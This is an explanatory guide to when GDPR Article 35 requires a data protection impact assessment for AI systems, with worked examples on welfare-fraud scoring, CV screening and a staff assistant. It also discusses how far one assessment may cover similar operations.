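# Data protection impact assessments for AI systems under GDPR Article 35: when they are required and how much one assessment can cover

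## What Article 35 requires, and from whom

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a documented assessment of the risks that a planned use of personal data creates for the people the data describe. Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to carry out a DPIA before they begin any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

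Suppose a city wants to find fraud among residents who receive welfare benefits. Its social services department plans to link benefit files with tax, housing and employment records, and to buy software that scores every recipient's risk of fraud. Investigators will then visit the people with the highest scores. Before any of this starts, the city has to decide whether a DPIA is due and, if so, whether it must cover only this round of scoring, future rounds as well, or the whole national scheme under which cities link such files. If parliament has already assessed the law behind the scheme, the city will also want to know whether it can rely on that assessment instead of doing its own.

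### Who owes the assessment

Article 4 of the regulation defines the main terms. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. The city's benefit files qualify, and so does each fraud score once the software attaches it to a name or case number. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting, linking, storing and deleting them. Fraud scoring is clearly profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

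Article 35 places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controller is the city. If the city makes those decisions with the tax office or a national benefits agency, they are joint controllers. The national data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, agree common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a guide to an optional form, asks joint controllers to define each party's obligations and tasks.

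A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The software company is a processor if it runs the scoring for the city on its own servers. Article 28 then requires it to help with the DPIA, but the city remains responsible for the result even if the company or a consultant writes all of it. A company that sells the city a program and never handles the files is neither controller nor processor for the scoring. If it obtains the files and reuses them to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that reuse because it has chosen the purpose, and it must carry out its own DPIA if the reuse is high-risk.

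A data protection officer advises an organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies. Public authorities must appoint one, except for courts acting in their judicial role, and so must companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or processing of sensitive data. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell officers how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it.

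### Article 35, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 35(1), if a type of processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must assess its impact before the processing starts. The controller's own exposure to lawsuits or bad press does not count as such a risk. The paragraph says high risk is more likely with new technology, but a DPIA can be required without it, so a fraud score that a clerk computes in a spreadsheet can need one as much as a score from a neural network.

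Under Article 35(1), a DPIA assesses "the envisaged processing operations", meaning what the controller plans to do with the data. This is narrower than the software as a product and different from the law that permits the project. The controller may use one DPIA for "a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks", so both the operations and their risks must be similar. Most disagreement about how much one DPIA can cover concerns this provision.

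Under paragraph 2, the controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The controller need not follow the advice, but the EDPB expects a record of what the officer recommended and how the controller responded, which makes it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

Paragraph 3 lists three cases that always need a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where it feeds decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way;
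- large-scale processing of specially protected data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
- systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places on a large scale.

The city's plan looks most like the first case. A project outside all three cases can still meet the general threshold in paragraph 1, because paragraph 3 introduces the list with the words "in particular".

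Under paragraphs 4 to 6, each national authority must publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and it may publish another of kinds that do not. If a list involves cross-border business, the authority must first put it through a coordination procedure with its counterparts in other member states.

The national lists apply for now, but this part of the article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Under its version, the EDPB would propose EU-wide lists and the Commission would adopt them. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would instead have the EDPB publish the lists, with a common template and method, and would keep the national lists valid until then. Neither version rewrites the duty in paragraph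 1, the minimum content or the exception for legislation. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position, which it needs before negotiations can begin.

Paragraph 7 sets the minimum content of an assessment. First, the controller must systematically describe the planned operations and their purposes. For the city, that means describing which files it links, what the software does with them and who sees the scores. Second, it must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, for example whether the city could find as much fraud with random checks or half the data. Third, it must assess the risks to people, such as an investigation of someone who did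 nothing wrong, or scores that single out one neighbourhood. Fourth, it must set out the measures it plans to take against those risks. The second part is easy to neglect once a risk table exists, but it is a separate test because a secure and accurate project can still collect far more data than its purpose needs.

Under paragraph 8, the assessment must take into account any approved industry code of conduct that the controller or its processor follows, but following a code does not replace the assessment. Under paragraph 9, the controller must seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". That wording gives the controller considerable discretion, and the paragraph also protects commercial and public interests and the security of the processing. If the city objects that a consultation might teach fraudsters which indicators to avoid, it could still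 ask a welfare-rights organisation about the plan in general terms. The EDPB asks controllers who consult nobody to explain why.

Under paragraph 10, paragraphs 1 to 7 do not apply where a law regulates the specific processing and a DPIA was part of the general impact assessment behind that law, unless the member state considers another DPIA necessary. Under paragraph 11, the controller must review after launch whether its practice still matches the DPIA, where necessary and at least when the risk changes. Adding a new data source to the fraud model, or extending the scores to another benefit, could change the risk.

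Article 35 does not require a controller to publish its DPIA. The controller must send the DPIA to the authority only when high risk remains, as part of what Article 36 calls prior consultation. If the authority thinks the planned processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can add six more for a complex case. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information.

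### Dates and fines

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016 and published it on 4 May 2016. It entered into force on 24 May 2016 but began to apply only on 25 May 2018. Organisations could use the two years between to prepare for the final text, but nobody could yet breach Article 35. An assessment written in 2013 or 2017 was therefore not required by Article 35. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced contained no general duty to carry out a DPIA.

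Article 83(4) sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 35 at €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €5 billion in turnover could be fined up to €100 million. The same maximum applies to a controller that skips prior consultation. A missing DPIA often accompanies a more serious breach, such as processing without any legal basis, for which Article 83(5) raises the limits to €20 million and 4%.

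The city may face different rules on fines, because Article 83(7) lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its authority can fine public bodies. Where a country has ruled out such fines, the authority can still order the city to change the processing or ban the processing entirely, and a ban may well harm a fraud-detection project more than a fine would.

### Which sources carry weight

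The texts cited in disputes about DPIAs do not all have equal force. The articles of the GDPR create the duty to carry out a DPIA. They apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data, ranks above the GDPR. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the member states separately. In some countries, including the Netherlands, a court can set aside a statute that breaches the convention, however good the project's DPIA was.

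The recitals are the 173 numbered explanations that precede the articles. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create or override a duty. They make a large difference to Article 36, which, read literally, requires consultation whenever the risk would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". That would cover nearly every DPIA, including those where safeguards have dealt with the risk. Recitals 84 and 94 point to a narrower reading, in which the controller consults only if it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means. Regulators have followed the recitals. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for example, tells organisations to look at the "residual risk" and says they need not consult once their measures have reduced a high risk.

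EDPB guidance ranks lower and does not bind courts. A controller may depart from it, but the regulators who wrote it also decide whom to investigate. For Article 35, the main text is the 2017 DPIA guidelines (WP248 rev.01), which the EDPB's predecessor wrote and the EDPB endorsed in May 2018. The EDPB still cited them in March 2026 as the reference for its new template.

National authorities also publish guidance, with much the same standing. Their lists under paragraph 4 carry more weight because the regulation gives them the power to make them. An authority's decision against a controller binds that controller unless a court overturns it. National courts hear appeals against these decisions and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what an article means. Its answer binds every court in the Union.

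### The United Kingdom and the police

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU and has amended it since. As of July 2026, Article 35 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) states the duty in the same words as the EU version. It has the Information Commissioner draw up the lists and omits the paragraph on coordination with other European authorities. The exception for legislation is worded more loosely. It requires that a DPIA for the processing formed part of an impact assessment under domestic law, but no longer expressly requires the law to regulate the specific operation.

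The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change the DPIA duty. The British government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) describes the most significant amendments section by section, and none are to Article 35. All the Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), and the July text of Article 35 still contains the full duty.

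The Act changed the law around DPIAs. Organisations can now take significant decisions by purely automated means in more circumstances, provided they inform people, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention. Non-public bodies also no longer have to do a detailed balancing of interests before using data for certain purposes, such as crime prevention. Neither change removes the need for a DPIA. If anything, the first will increase the number of DPIAs, because automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions is the first case listed in paragraph 3.

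The GDPR does not apply when police forces, prosecutors and similar bodies process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. They follow a separate directive, (EU) 2016/680, which each member state has written into its own law. Article 27 of that directive requires a DPIA at the same high-risk threshold as Article 35, but it has no list of cases, no provision on a single assessment for similar operations and no exception for legislation. In the United Kingdom, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers law enforcement and Part 4 covers the intelligence services.

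Whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive applies depends on who processes the data and why. A welfare department that checks whether residents are entitled to their benefits works under the GDPR, even when it is looking for fraud. If it passes a suspicious file to the police for a criminal investigation, the police handle that file under the directive. The department's own data linking and scoring remain subject to Article 35.

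## Deciding whether an AI system needs an assessment

A controller can usually decide whether an AI system needs a DPIA by making three checks. It compares the planned processing with the three cases in Article 35(3), then with the list its national authority has published, and then with nine criteria that the regulators agreed in 2017. If the processing matches one of the three cases or an entry on the list, the controller must carry out a DPIA and can stop checking. The nine criteria require more judgment, and they apply to many AI systems that neither the article nor a list mentions.

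All three checks apply to the risk before safeguards. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) tie the need for a DPIA to the number of criteria a plan meets, "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". So the city that wants to score its welfare recipients cannot skip the DPIA by promising to encrypt the files and train its investigators, and should cover those measures in the DPIA instead.

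### Automated evaluation that feeds decisions

Article 35(3)(a) covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people when it is used to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The "systematic" requirement is easy to meet. The Article 29 Working Party considers processing systematic if it follows a system, is organised or methodical, belongs to a general plan for collecting data, or forms part of a strategy. Software that applies the same model to every file is methodical, so nearly every AI system in regular use qualifies. A caseworker who pastes a single file into a chatbot once is probably not processing data systematically, but may well be breaking other rules.

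The guidelines do not define "extensive". The ICO takes it to mean covering a large area, a wide range of data or a large number of people. The city's plan is extensive in all three senses. An employer that ranks twelve applicants for one job is evaluating them systematically but hardly extensively, so it must then check the national list and the nine criteria.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit that the law provides. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In separate guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, revised in 2018), the same regulators asked whether a decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect would last, and whether it could exclude the person or discriminate against them. Their examples include decisions about access to credit,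 jobs, health care and education. A film recommendation would not normally have a similarly significant effect.

The city would have a weak argument that its score decides nothing because it only selects the people whom investigators visit. A home visit is intrusive in itself, and the city may stop or reclaim a benefit because of what the investigators find there. Having a human make the final decision does not help the city either. Article 22, which restricts automated decisions, applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35(3)(a) does not include that word. The regulators concluded in WP251 that Article 35(3)(a) also covers decisions in which people take part.

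### Scores that another organisation relies on

Often one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused one applicant a loan because of such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed the lenders, who made the decisions.

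The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that computing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender that formally takes the decision cannot explain the score to applicants and the agency that could explain it would not have to.

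The judgment interprets Article 22 and does not mention when a DPIA is due, but Article 35(3)(a) describes the effects of a decision in almost the same words as Article 22, so a credit agency can hardly leave the DPIA to its customers. The same reasoning applies to a firm that sells landlords a risk score for each prospective tenant, or a national benefits agency that sends cities a fraud score for each recipient. The landlord and the city must also make their own checks, because they base decisions on the score.

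How strongly a recipient relies on a score is a question of fact. If lenders turn down 95 of every 100 people with a low score, the agency will struggle to show that the lenders decide independently. If lenders often depart from the score, it may not be a decision under Article 22. That would matter less for the DPIA, since Article 35(3)(a) requires only that someone base decisions on the evaluation, which need not itself be a decision.

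### Large-scale sensitive data and public places

Article 35(3)(b) concerns large-scale processing of data on criminal convictions or of "special categories" of data. These include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. A dataset can contain special category data without having a field for it. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice held that data belong to a special category even if they reveal such information only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. In the city's files, a disability benefit reveals something about the recipient's health.

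The GDPR sets no number for "large scale". The Article 29 Working Party recommends looking at four things:

- how many people the processing concerns, as a number or as a share of the relevant population;
- how much data, and how many kinds of data, the controller processes;
- how long the processing lasts;
- how large an area it covers.

Under Recital 91, an individual doctor or lawyer who keeps files on patients or clients is not processing data on a large scale. A hospital does process data on a large scale. Some national authorities have set thresholds between these two cases. The Dutch authority, for instance, treats a general practice as large-scale once it has more than 10,000 patients. For the city, the share of the population matters more than the number of people. A town with only 900 welfare recipients still covers its entire welfare population if it scores all of them.

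Article 35(3)(c) covers large-scale systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas, which the Working Party takes to mean any place open to any member of the public, such as a street, a shopping centre or a library. Facial recognition at a railway station is a clear AI example. Software that collects public social media posts fits this provision poorly, since a website is not an area in the ordinary sense. But the Working Party, applying the nine criteria, lists gathering public social media data to build profiles as an example of processing likely to need a DPIA.

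### National lists

The lists under Article 35(4) differ considerably in how they treat AI. The German authorities' 2018 joint list for the private sector names AI explicitly and requires a DPIA when an organisation uses it to process personal data in order to steer its interaction with people or evaluate personal aspects of them. The list gives the example of a customer support system that advises customers in conversation. Public bodies in Germany have to check the list of their own federal or state authority instead.

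The French authority, the CNIL, published a list of 14 kinds of processing in 2018, organised by purpose. AI is not a separate entry. One entry covers profiling for human resources, for example by a recruitment algorithm that selects candidates. Others cover profiling that may exclude people from a contract and profiling that uses data from outside sources.

The list from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes techniques together with their effects. It includes using profiling or "algorithmic means" as an element in deciding who gets access to a service, and linking separate datasets where this contributes significantly to profiling. The words "as an element" are broad enough to cover a score that a human reads alongside other documents.

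The Dutch list of 2019 comes closest to the city's plan. It includes large-scale or systematic processing to combat fraud, with fraud control by social services as one example. A Dutch city could conclude from that entry alone that it needs an assessment. The list also has separate entries for profiling, credit scores, and the sharing of sensitive data in partnerships between public bodies and other parties.

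Whether a customer-support chatbot needs a DPIA can depend on the country. Germany's list requires one. In France, Ireland or the Netherlands, a company whose chatbot does no profiling and makes no decisions would probably find no matching entry and would then apply the nine criteria. It could still have to carry out a DPIA, because a system's absence from a list does not exempt it. When the EDPB reviewed the first 22 draft lists in September 2018, it asked authorities to state clearly that their lists were not exhaustive.

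Some authorities also publish a list of processing that needs no DPIA, as Article 35(5) allows. The Article 29 Working Party considers that such an exemption applies only if the processing falls strictly within its terms. The French exemption for routine staff management covers employers with fewer than 250 people but excludes profiling. A small French firm that adds a candidate-ranking tool to its personnel software therefore cannot rely on this exemption.

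### The nine criteria and the rule of two

The Article 29 Working Party drew its criteria from Article 35 and the recitals. They overlap with the three cases but are wider.

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction. A bank that screens customers against a fraud database meets this one.
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Processing that has little or no effect on people does not count.
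3. Systematic monitoring, including through computer networks as well as in public places.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data. This goes beyond the special categories and can include location, financial details, emails, diaries and personal notes.
5. Processing on a large scale.
6. Matching or combining datasets in a way that exceeds people's reasonable expectations, for example because different organisations collected them for different purposes.
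7. Data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients, asylum seekers and employees, or anyone else in a clearly weaker position than the controller.
8. Innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions.
9. Processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or from using a service or contract, such as a credit check before a loan.

In most cases, a controller can assume that processing which meets two criteria needs a DPIA. The Working Party adds that one criterion may be enough, and that processing is more likely to be high risk the more criteria it meets. In its examples, a camera system that singles out cars on a motorway and reads their number plates meets two criteria, systematic monitoring and innovative technology, so it needs a DPIA. A company's monitoring of its employees' workstations and internet use also meets two criteria and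 needs one. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers meets only the large-scale criterion and does not need a DPIA. Neither does a web shop that chooses advertisements for vintage car parts based on what a visitor has viewed on its site.

The number of criteria a system meets is an imperfect guide to whether it needs a DPIA. An individual doctor's files meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, yet the Working Party says they don't require one, in line with recital 91. Several criteria can also describe much the same fact. A national credit-rating database meets three because it scores people, supports automated decisions about them and keeps some of them from getting a loan, but these could fairly be called a single risk. Systems that rank or select people therefore meet two criteria easily, and the count alone is a poor measure of how serious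 the risk is. Two criteria is still a sensible threshold for screening, because a needless DPIA takes some staff time, whereas a missing one can leave a serious risk unexamined until it has harmed someone.

### Is every AI system innovative?

Using new technology does not by itself mean that an AI system needs a DPIA. Article 35(1) mentions new technologies and innovation is the eighth criterion, but the rule of thumb is that processing needs a DPIA when it meets two criteria. The EDPB said in its 2018 opinions on the national lists that innovative technology alone does not necessarily make processing high-risk, but that it calls for a DPIA when combined with at least one other criterion.

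The ICO's list likewise gives artificial intelligence as an example of innovative technology and requires a DPIA when the processing also meets another criterion from the 2017 guidelines. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO expects the use of AI to need a DPIA in "the vast majority of cases". These positions are compatible because organisations mostly use AI on personal data to score people, search large collections or make decisions, and each of those uses tends to meet a second criterion.

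The CNIL is more sceptical about novelty, and its 2024 guidance on developing AI systems does not treat AI as automatically innovative. It judges innovation by the state of technological knowledge, not by whether the technique is new to the organisation. The criterion generally excludes methods that researchers have validated over several years and that have proved themselves in real conditions, but it covers newer techniques whose risks are still poorly understood. A welfare-fraud score from a logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, would therefore not be innovative, though it would need a DPIA for other reasons.

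Language models may still count as innovative at the end of 2026, even though so many people use them. The Article 29 Working Party included the innovation criterion because the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown. On that reasoning, a spam filter that has run for fifteen years is no longer innovative. An assistant that reads a company's files, writes answers and sends messages on its own probably still is, because its owner cannot easily predict what it will reveal or to whom.

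Training a model and using it are different processing operations, and they tend to meet different criteria. A company that trains a language model on text from the web does not usually evaluate the people in that text or make decisions about them, so the first, second and ninth criteria may not apply. But the text probably describes a very large number of people, combines sources that those people never expected anyone to combine, and contains health details and posts by children. The company would therefore meet four criteria, without counting innovation. A firm that adjusts an existing model with a few hundred product descriptions, none of them about people, is not processing personal data in that step, so Article 35 does not apply to it.

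According to the CNIL, whether processing is large-scale depends on the personal data and the people they concern, so a large dataset does not automatically qualify. Ten million photographs of machine parts, for example, would involve hardly any people. The CNIL also presumes that a DPIA is necessary for developing any system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, if its development or use involves personal data. These systems include many tools for recruitment and for deciding on welfare benefits.

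The EDPB has not published an equivalent rule for AI. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, deals mainly with whether a trained model can count as anonymous and whether developers can rely on their legitimate interests as a legal basis. It describes DPIAs as an important part of accountability where the processing is likely to be high-risk, but its scope does not cover the analysis of Article 35. To decide whether a DPIA is required, a developer still has to use the national lists and the 2017 criteria.

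Whether a deployed model needs an assessment depends on how it is used. The same language model can summarise published court judgments for a law student or rank asylum seekers by credibility for a ministry. The organisation that deploys it therefore has to check whether its own use requires an assessment, whatever the developer concluded about training.

### Three systems checked against the criteria

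The city's welfare-fraud plan is the first of three examples. In the second, a retailer receives 15,000 job applications a year. Software built on a language model scores each CV against the job description, and recruiters read only the 3,000 highest-scoring CVs. In the third, an engineering firm gives its 400 employees an assistant, also built on a language model, that drafts emails and answers questions using files on the shared drive. The drive holds project files and customer correspondence but no personnel files. The supplier deletes prompts after 30 days and may not train on them, and managers cannot see who asked what.

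| Criterion | Welfare-fraud score | CV-screening tool | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | Yes: predicts fraud | Yes: ranks applicants | No |
| 2. Automated decisions with significant effects | Probably: selects people for home visits | Yes: 12,000 applicants drop out unread | No |
| 3. Systematic monitoring | Possibly, if the city rescores everyone each month | No | No, as long as managers cannot see use |
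| 4. Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes: finances, and health through disability benefits | Possibly: CVs can reveal illness, religion or union work | Probably: emails and letters on the drive |
| 5. Large scale | Yes: all recipients in the city | Probably: 15,000 people a year | Unclear: few employees, perhaps many customers |
| 6. Matching or combining datasets | Yes: benefits, tax, housing and employment | No, unless it adds social media | Possibly: searches files from unrelated projects |
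| 7. Vulnerable people | Yes: they depend on the city for income | Yes: applicants have little power over an employer | Yes: employees |
| 8. Innovative technology | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Prevents use of a right, service or contract | Possibly, if the city suspends payments during an investigation | Yes: stands between applicants and a job | No |
| DPIA? | Yes | Yes | Probably |

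The fraud score clearly meets five criteria, and it falls under Article 35(3)(a) anyway. The CV tool would need a DPIA even if the retailer replaced the language model with a keyword filter. The filter would not be innovative, but it would still rank people and remove 12,000 of them. Even if the retailer tried to avoid the second criterion by having a recruiter glance at every rejected CV, the tool would still meet the first, seventh and ninth.

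The staff assistant is the hard case. It doesn't decide anyone's pay or career, but it clearly meets two criteria, because employees count as vulnerable and the technology is new. Almost any AI tool for office work would meet the same two. However, the assistant's access to the shared drive makes it hard to argue that, as with the doctor's files, the count overstates the risk. If a customer once enclosed a medical certificate with a complaint, the assistant might quote it to an engineer who would never have opened the letter. The better choice is a short DPIA that concentrates on what the assistant can search and who sees the answers. A German firm should also check whether the list entry on AI that steers interaction with people covers a conversational tool for its staff.

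Small changes in configuration can affect whether the firm needs a DPIA. If it turns off the search function, forbids staff to enter personal data and uses the assistant only to polish technical manuals, it can reasonably argue that it does not need one. The case for a DPIA is clear, however, if the firm sends managers a weekly report on each employee's prompts, because it has then built a monitoring system much like the one in the Working Party's example.

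### Recording a decision not to carry out a DPIA

If a controller decides that its processing is not likely to be high-risk even though it meets the criteria, the Article 29 Working Party expects the controller to justify and document its reasons and to include the data protection officer's views. Where it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommends doing one. A controller whose processing meets none of the criteria should also keep a note of its reasons, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance and an authority may ask years later why there is no DPIA.

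No form is compulsory. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a version for public consultation, is meant for controllers that carry out a DPIA, but its opening table also works as a checklist for those that do not. The table lists the possible reasons for a DPIA in order: the three cases in Article 35(3), obligations under national law, the nine criteria, and softer reasons such as a recommendation from the data protection officer or from the people affected. A final entry covers existing processing whose risks have changed. The order could mislead, because the template mentions national lists only as an example under "other", after the nine criteria. A match with a list is binding and a match with the criteria is not, so it is better to check the list first.

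If the engineering firm chooses the version of the assistant without a search function, it could fit a useful record on two pages. The firm would name the product, version and settings, state what staff may use the assistant for, explain why none of the three cases applies, and give the date on which it checked the national list. It would then go through all nine criteria, including the two that count against it, and explain that the risk is still low because the assistant receives technical text, affects no decisions about employees and keeps no log that a manager can open. The record would end with the data protection officer's opinion, the firm's answer if the two disagree, and the name of the person who decided.

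The record should also state which changes would require revisiting the decision, such as connecting the assistant to the shared drive. Otherwise, someone in the IT department could switch on the search function a year later without knowing that the decision depended on it being off.

Using a reputable supplier is not a sufficient reason to skip a DPIA, and neither is running the tool only as a pilot. A pilot that uses real people's data is processing, and Article 35 has no exception for trials. If the firm decides against a DPIA, the rest of the GDPR still applies. The firm needs a legal basis and adequate security, and it has to enter the assistant in its record of processing activities where Article 30 requires one.

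### The proposed EU-wide lists

The Digital Omnibus, still a bill, would replace the national lists with EU-wide ones. The list of processing that needs no DPIA is optional today and would become mandatory. The Commission's version would let the Commission revise the EDPB's drafts before adopting them.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the bill in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026, which the legal news site Lexgo described as conditional support overall. On Article 35, they welcomed common lists but wanted the EDPB, not the Commission, to have the final say. Whoever controls the lists could require assessments for customer chatbots across the EU, or exempt them.

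The member states sided with the data protection authorities on this point. The June draft from the Council of the EU leaves the lists to the EDPB, which would have to publish them within nine months of the date the new regulation begins to apply and review them at least every three years. The Commission could give legal force to the common template, but not to the lists. Controllers and processors would also have to pay particular regard to the lists when they design safeguards under Article 25. The member states kept negotiating after June, and their final wording is in the mandate of 21 October (document 14756/26).

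A common list would help a company that offers the same service in several countries. It could also remove entries that people now rely on. If the EU list had nothing like the German entry on AI, a German company with a support chatbot would have to apply the general threshold in Article 35(1), as a French company does now.

None of this is close to becoming law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament did not expect to settle its own position before February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone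 for its *Ranking*. On 7 December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

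## Choosing what one assessment covers: a project, a group of similar projects or a programme

A controller that needs a DPIA has to decide how much the DPIA will cover. Suppose 30 cities plan to score welfare recipients with the same software under a national scheme. Each city could write its own DPIA, the 30 could share one, or the ministry behind the scheme could assess the whole programme for them. The cities can share most of the work on the software, but each has to look at local facts that affect the risk, such as how common fraud is and what happens to people with high scores.

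### What Article 35(1) and Recital 92 allow

The second sentence of Article 35(1) lets controllers choose to cover similar operations with similar high risks in one DPIA. A city may always write a DPIA for its own project alone, so it needs a justification only if it shares one. If two cities run identical software on the same kinds of file, but one sends high scorers a letter and the other stops their payments, the risks are not similar even though the operations look alike.

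Under Recital 92, it "may be reasonable and economical" for a DPIA to cover more than one project, for example when public bodies set up a common application or platform, or when controllers introduce a common application across an industry or for a widely used activity. The 30 cities fit the first example well, which is a reason to consider a single DPIA. But Article 35 still requires their operations to be similar, and a common platform does not prove that they are.

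Neither text uses the word "programme", which in practice describes two different arrangements. Some programmes repeat one operation in many places, as the fraud scheme would, and as the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI did under one national law. Others link different operations in a chain, such as taking a medical sample, storing the result and telephoning the patient's contacts. The similarity rule matters for the first kind but not for a chain, because the first sentence of Article 35(1) already requires the controller to assess "the envisaged processing operations" together. The controller also cannot assess their impact properly without examining how each operation feeds the next.

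A central DPIA for a repeated operation can overlook local differences. When operations form a chain, each may have its own DPIA while nobody assesses the connections between them.

### When operations are similar enough

The Article 29 Working Party compares operations by their nature, scope, context, purpose and risks. Article 35(1) uses the first four to decide whether processing is high-risk at all. The explainer for the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) gives them more content:

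- Nature is how the controller handles the data, including the technology.
- Scope is the extent of the processing, including its scale and how often it affects each person.
- Context includes the controller's relationship with the people concerned and whether any of them are vulnerable.
- Purpose is the specific reason for using the data.

The Working Party reasons that a DPIA exists to study new situations, so a controller doesn't need a new one for an operation that someone has already assessed in the same context and for the same purpose. It expects this mainly where similar technology collects the same sort of data for the same purposes. For example, several municipalities that each set up a similar camera system can share a DPIA, although each remains a separate controller, and a railway company can cover the cameras in all its stations with one DPIA.

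Cameras are an easy case because those on different platforms do much the same thing. But the railway's DPIA would presumably no longer cover a station that added facial recognition, and a municipality that pointed its cameras at an addiction clinic's entrance would have changed the context of the processing.

The Working Party is stricter about reusing an existing DPIA. Operations covered by one DPIA must be "similar", but a controller can use the results of an earlier DPIA instead of doing its own only if the processing is "very similar". The Working Party cites the same sentence of Article 35(1) for both and does not explain the difference. A sensible reason would be that controllers who plan a DPIA together can still examine each project, whereas a controller who reuses a finished one adopts assumptions that others made about their own circumstances.

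When separate controllers rely on one reference DPIA, the Working Party requires them to share it or make it public, to carry out the measures it describes, and to justify using a single DPIA. A city therefore cannot rely on a reference DPIA that assumes a caseworker checks every flagged file before anyone visits if the city has too few caseworkers to do so.

Joint controllers should set out in their DPIA which of them is responsible for each measure. If the ministry and a city jointly run the scoring, for instance, the ministry might test the model for bias while the city corrects outdated files. Without that division, each could assume that the other had done the testing. The Working Party also expects each controller to state its needs and share useful information without disclosing trade secrets or exposing security weaknesses.

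### How national authorities treat scope

British guidance is the most permissive about reuse. The ICO's *What is a DPIA?* allows one DPIA for a group of similar operations and a joint DPIA for a group project or an industry-wide initiative. It also says an organisation may be able to rely on an existing DPIA of "a similar processing operation with similar risks", and does not say the operation must be "very" similar. The organisation must then review the DPIA after changes, including those outside its control, such as a newly discovered security flaw or public concern about that type of processing.

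In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments* bases an assessment on "a defined project" rather than everything an organisation does, but it lets a controller treat one of its functions, or a whole programme of changes, as a project. An Irish ministry could therefore call the fraud scheme a single project, but the risks could still differ between cities. Like the Working Party, the Irish authority asks that processing be very similar before an assessment is reused. Its *Sample DPIA Template* (2024) leaves controllers to add whatever else is needed "on a project-by-project basis".

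The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also requires a close match. Under its *When do I not have to conduct a DPIA?* (2020), a controller can skip the DPIA if its processing is very similar to processing that already has one. Dutch central government takes a broader approach. The KCBR's *Model DPIA Rijksdienst* (2026), from the government's centre for policy and regulation rather than the regulator, relies on Recital 92 to tell ministries that a DPIA need not be limited to one process, product or controller. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Accountability on the ground part II* (2021) likewise states that joint DPIAs can suit EU institutions that carry out the same kind of processing.

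None of the three national authorities explains in this guidance how much two projects can differ and still count as similar. They also don't discuss what matters most for a scoring system, such as the cut-off score or the number of wrong results in a particular population.

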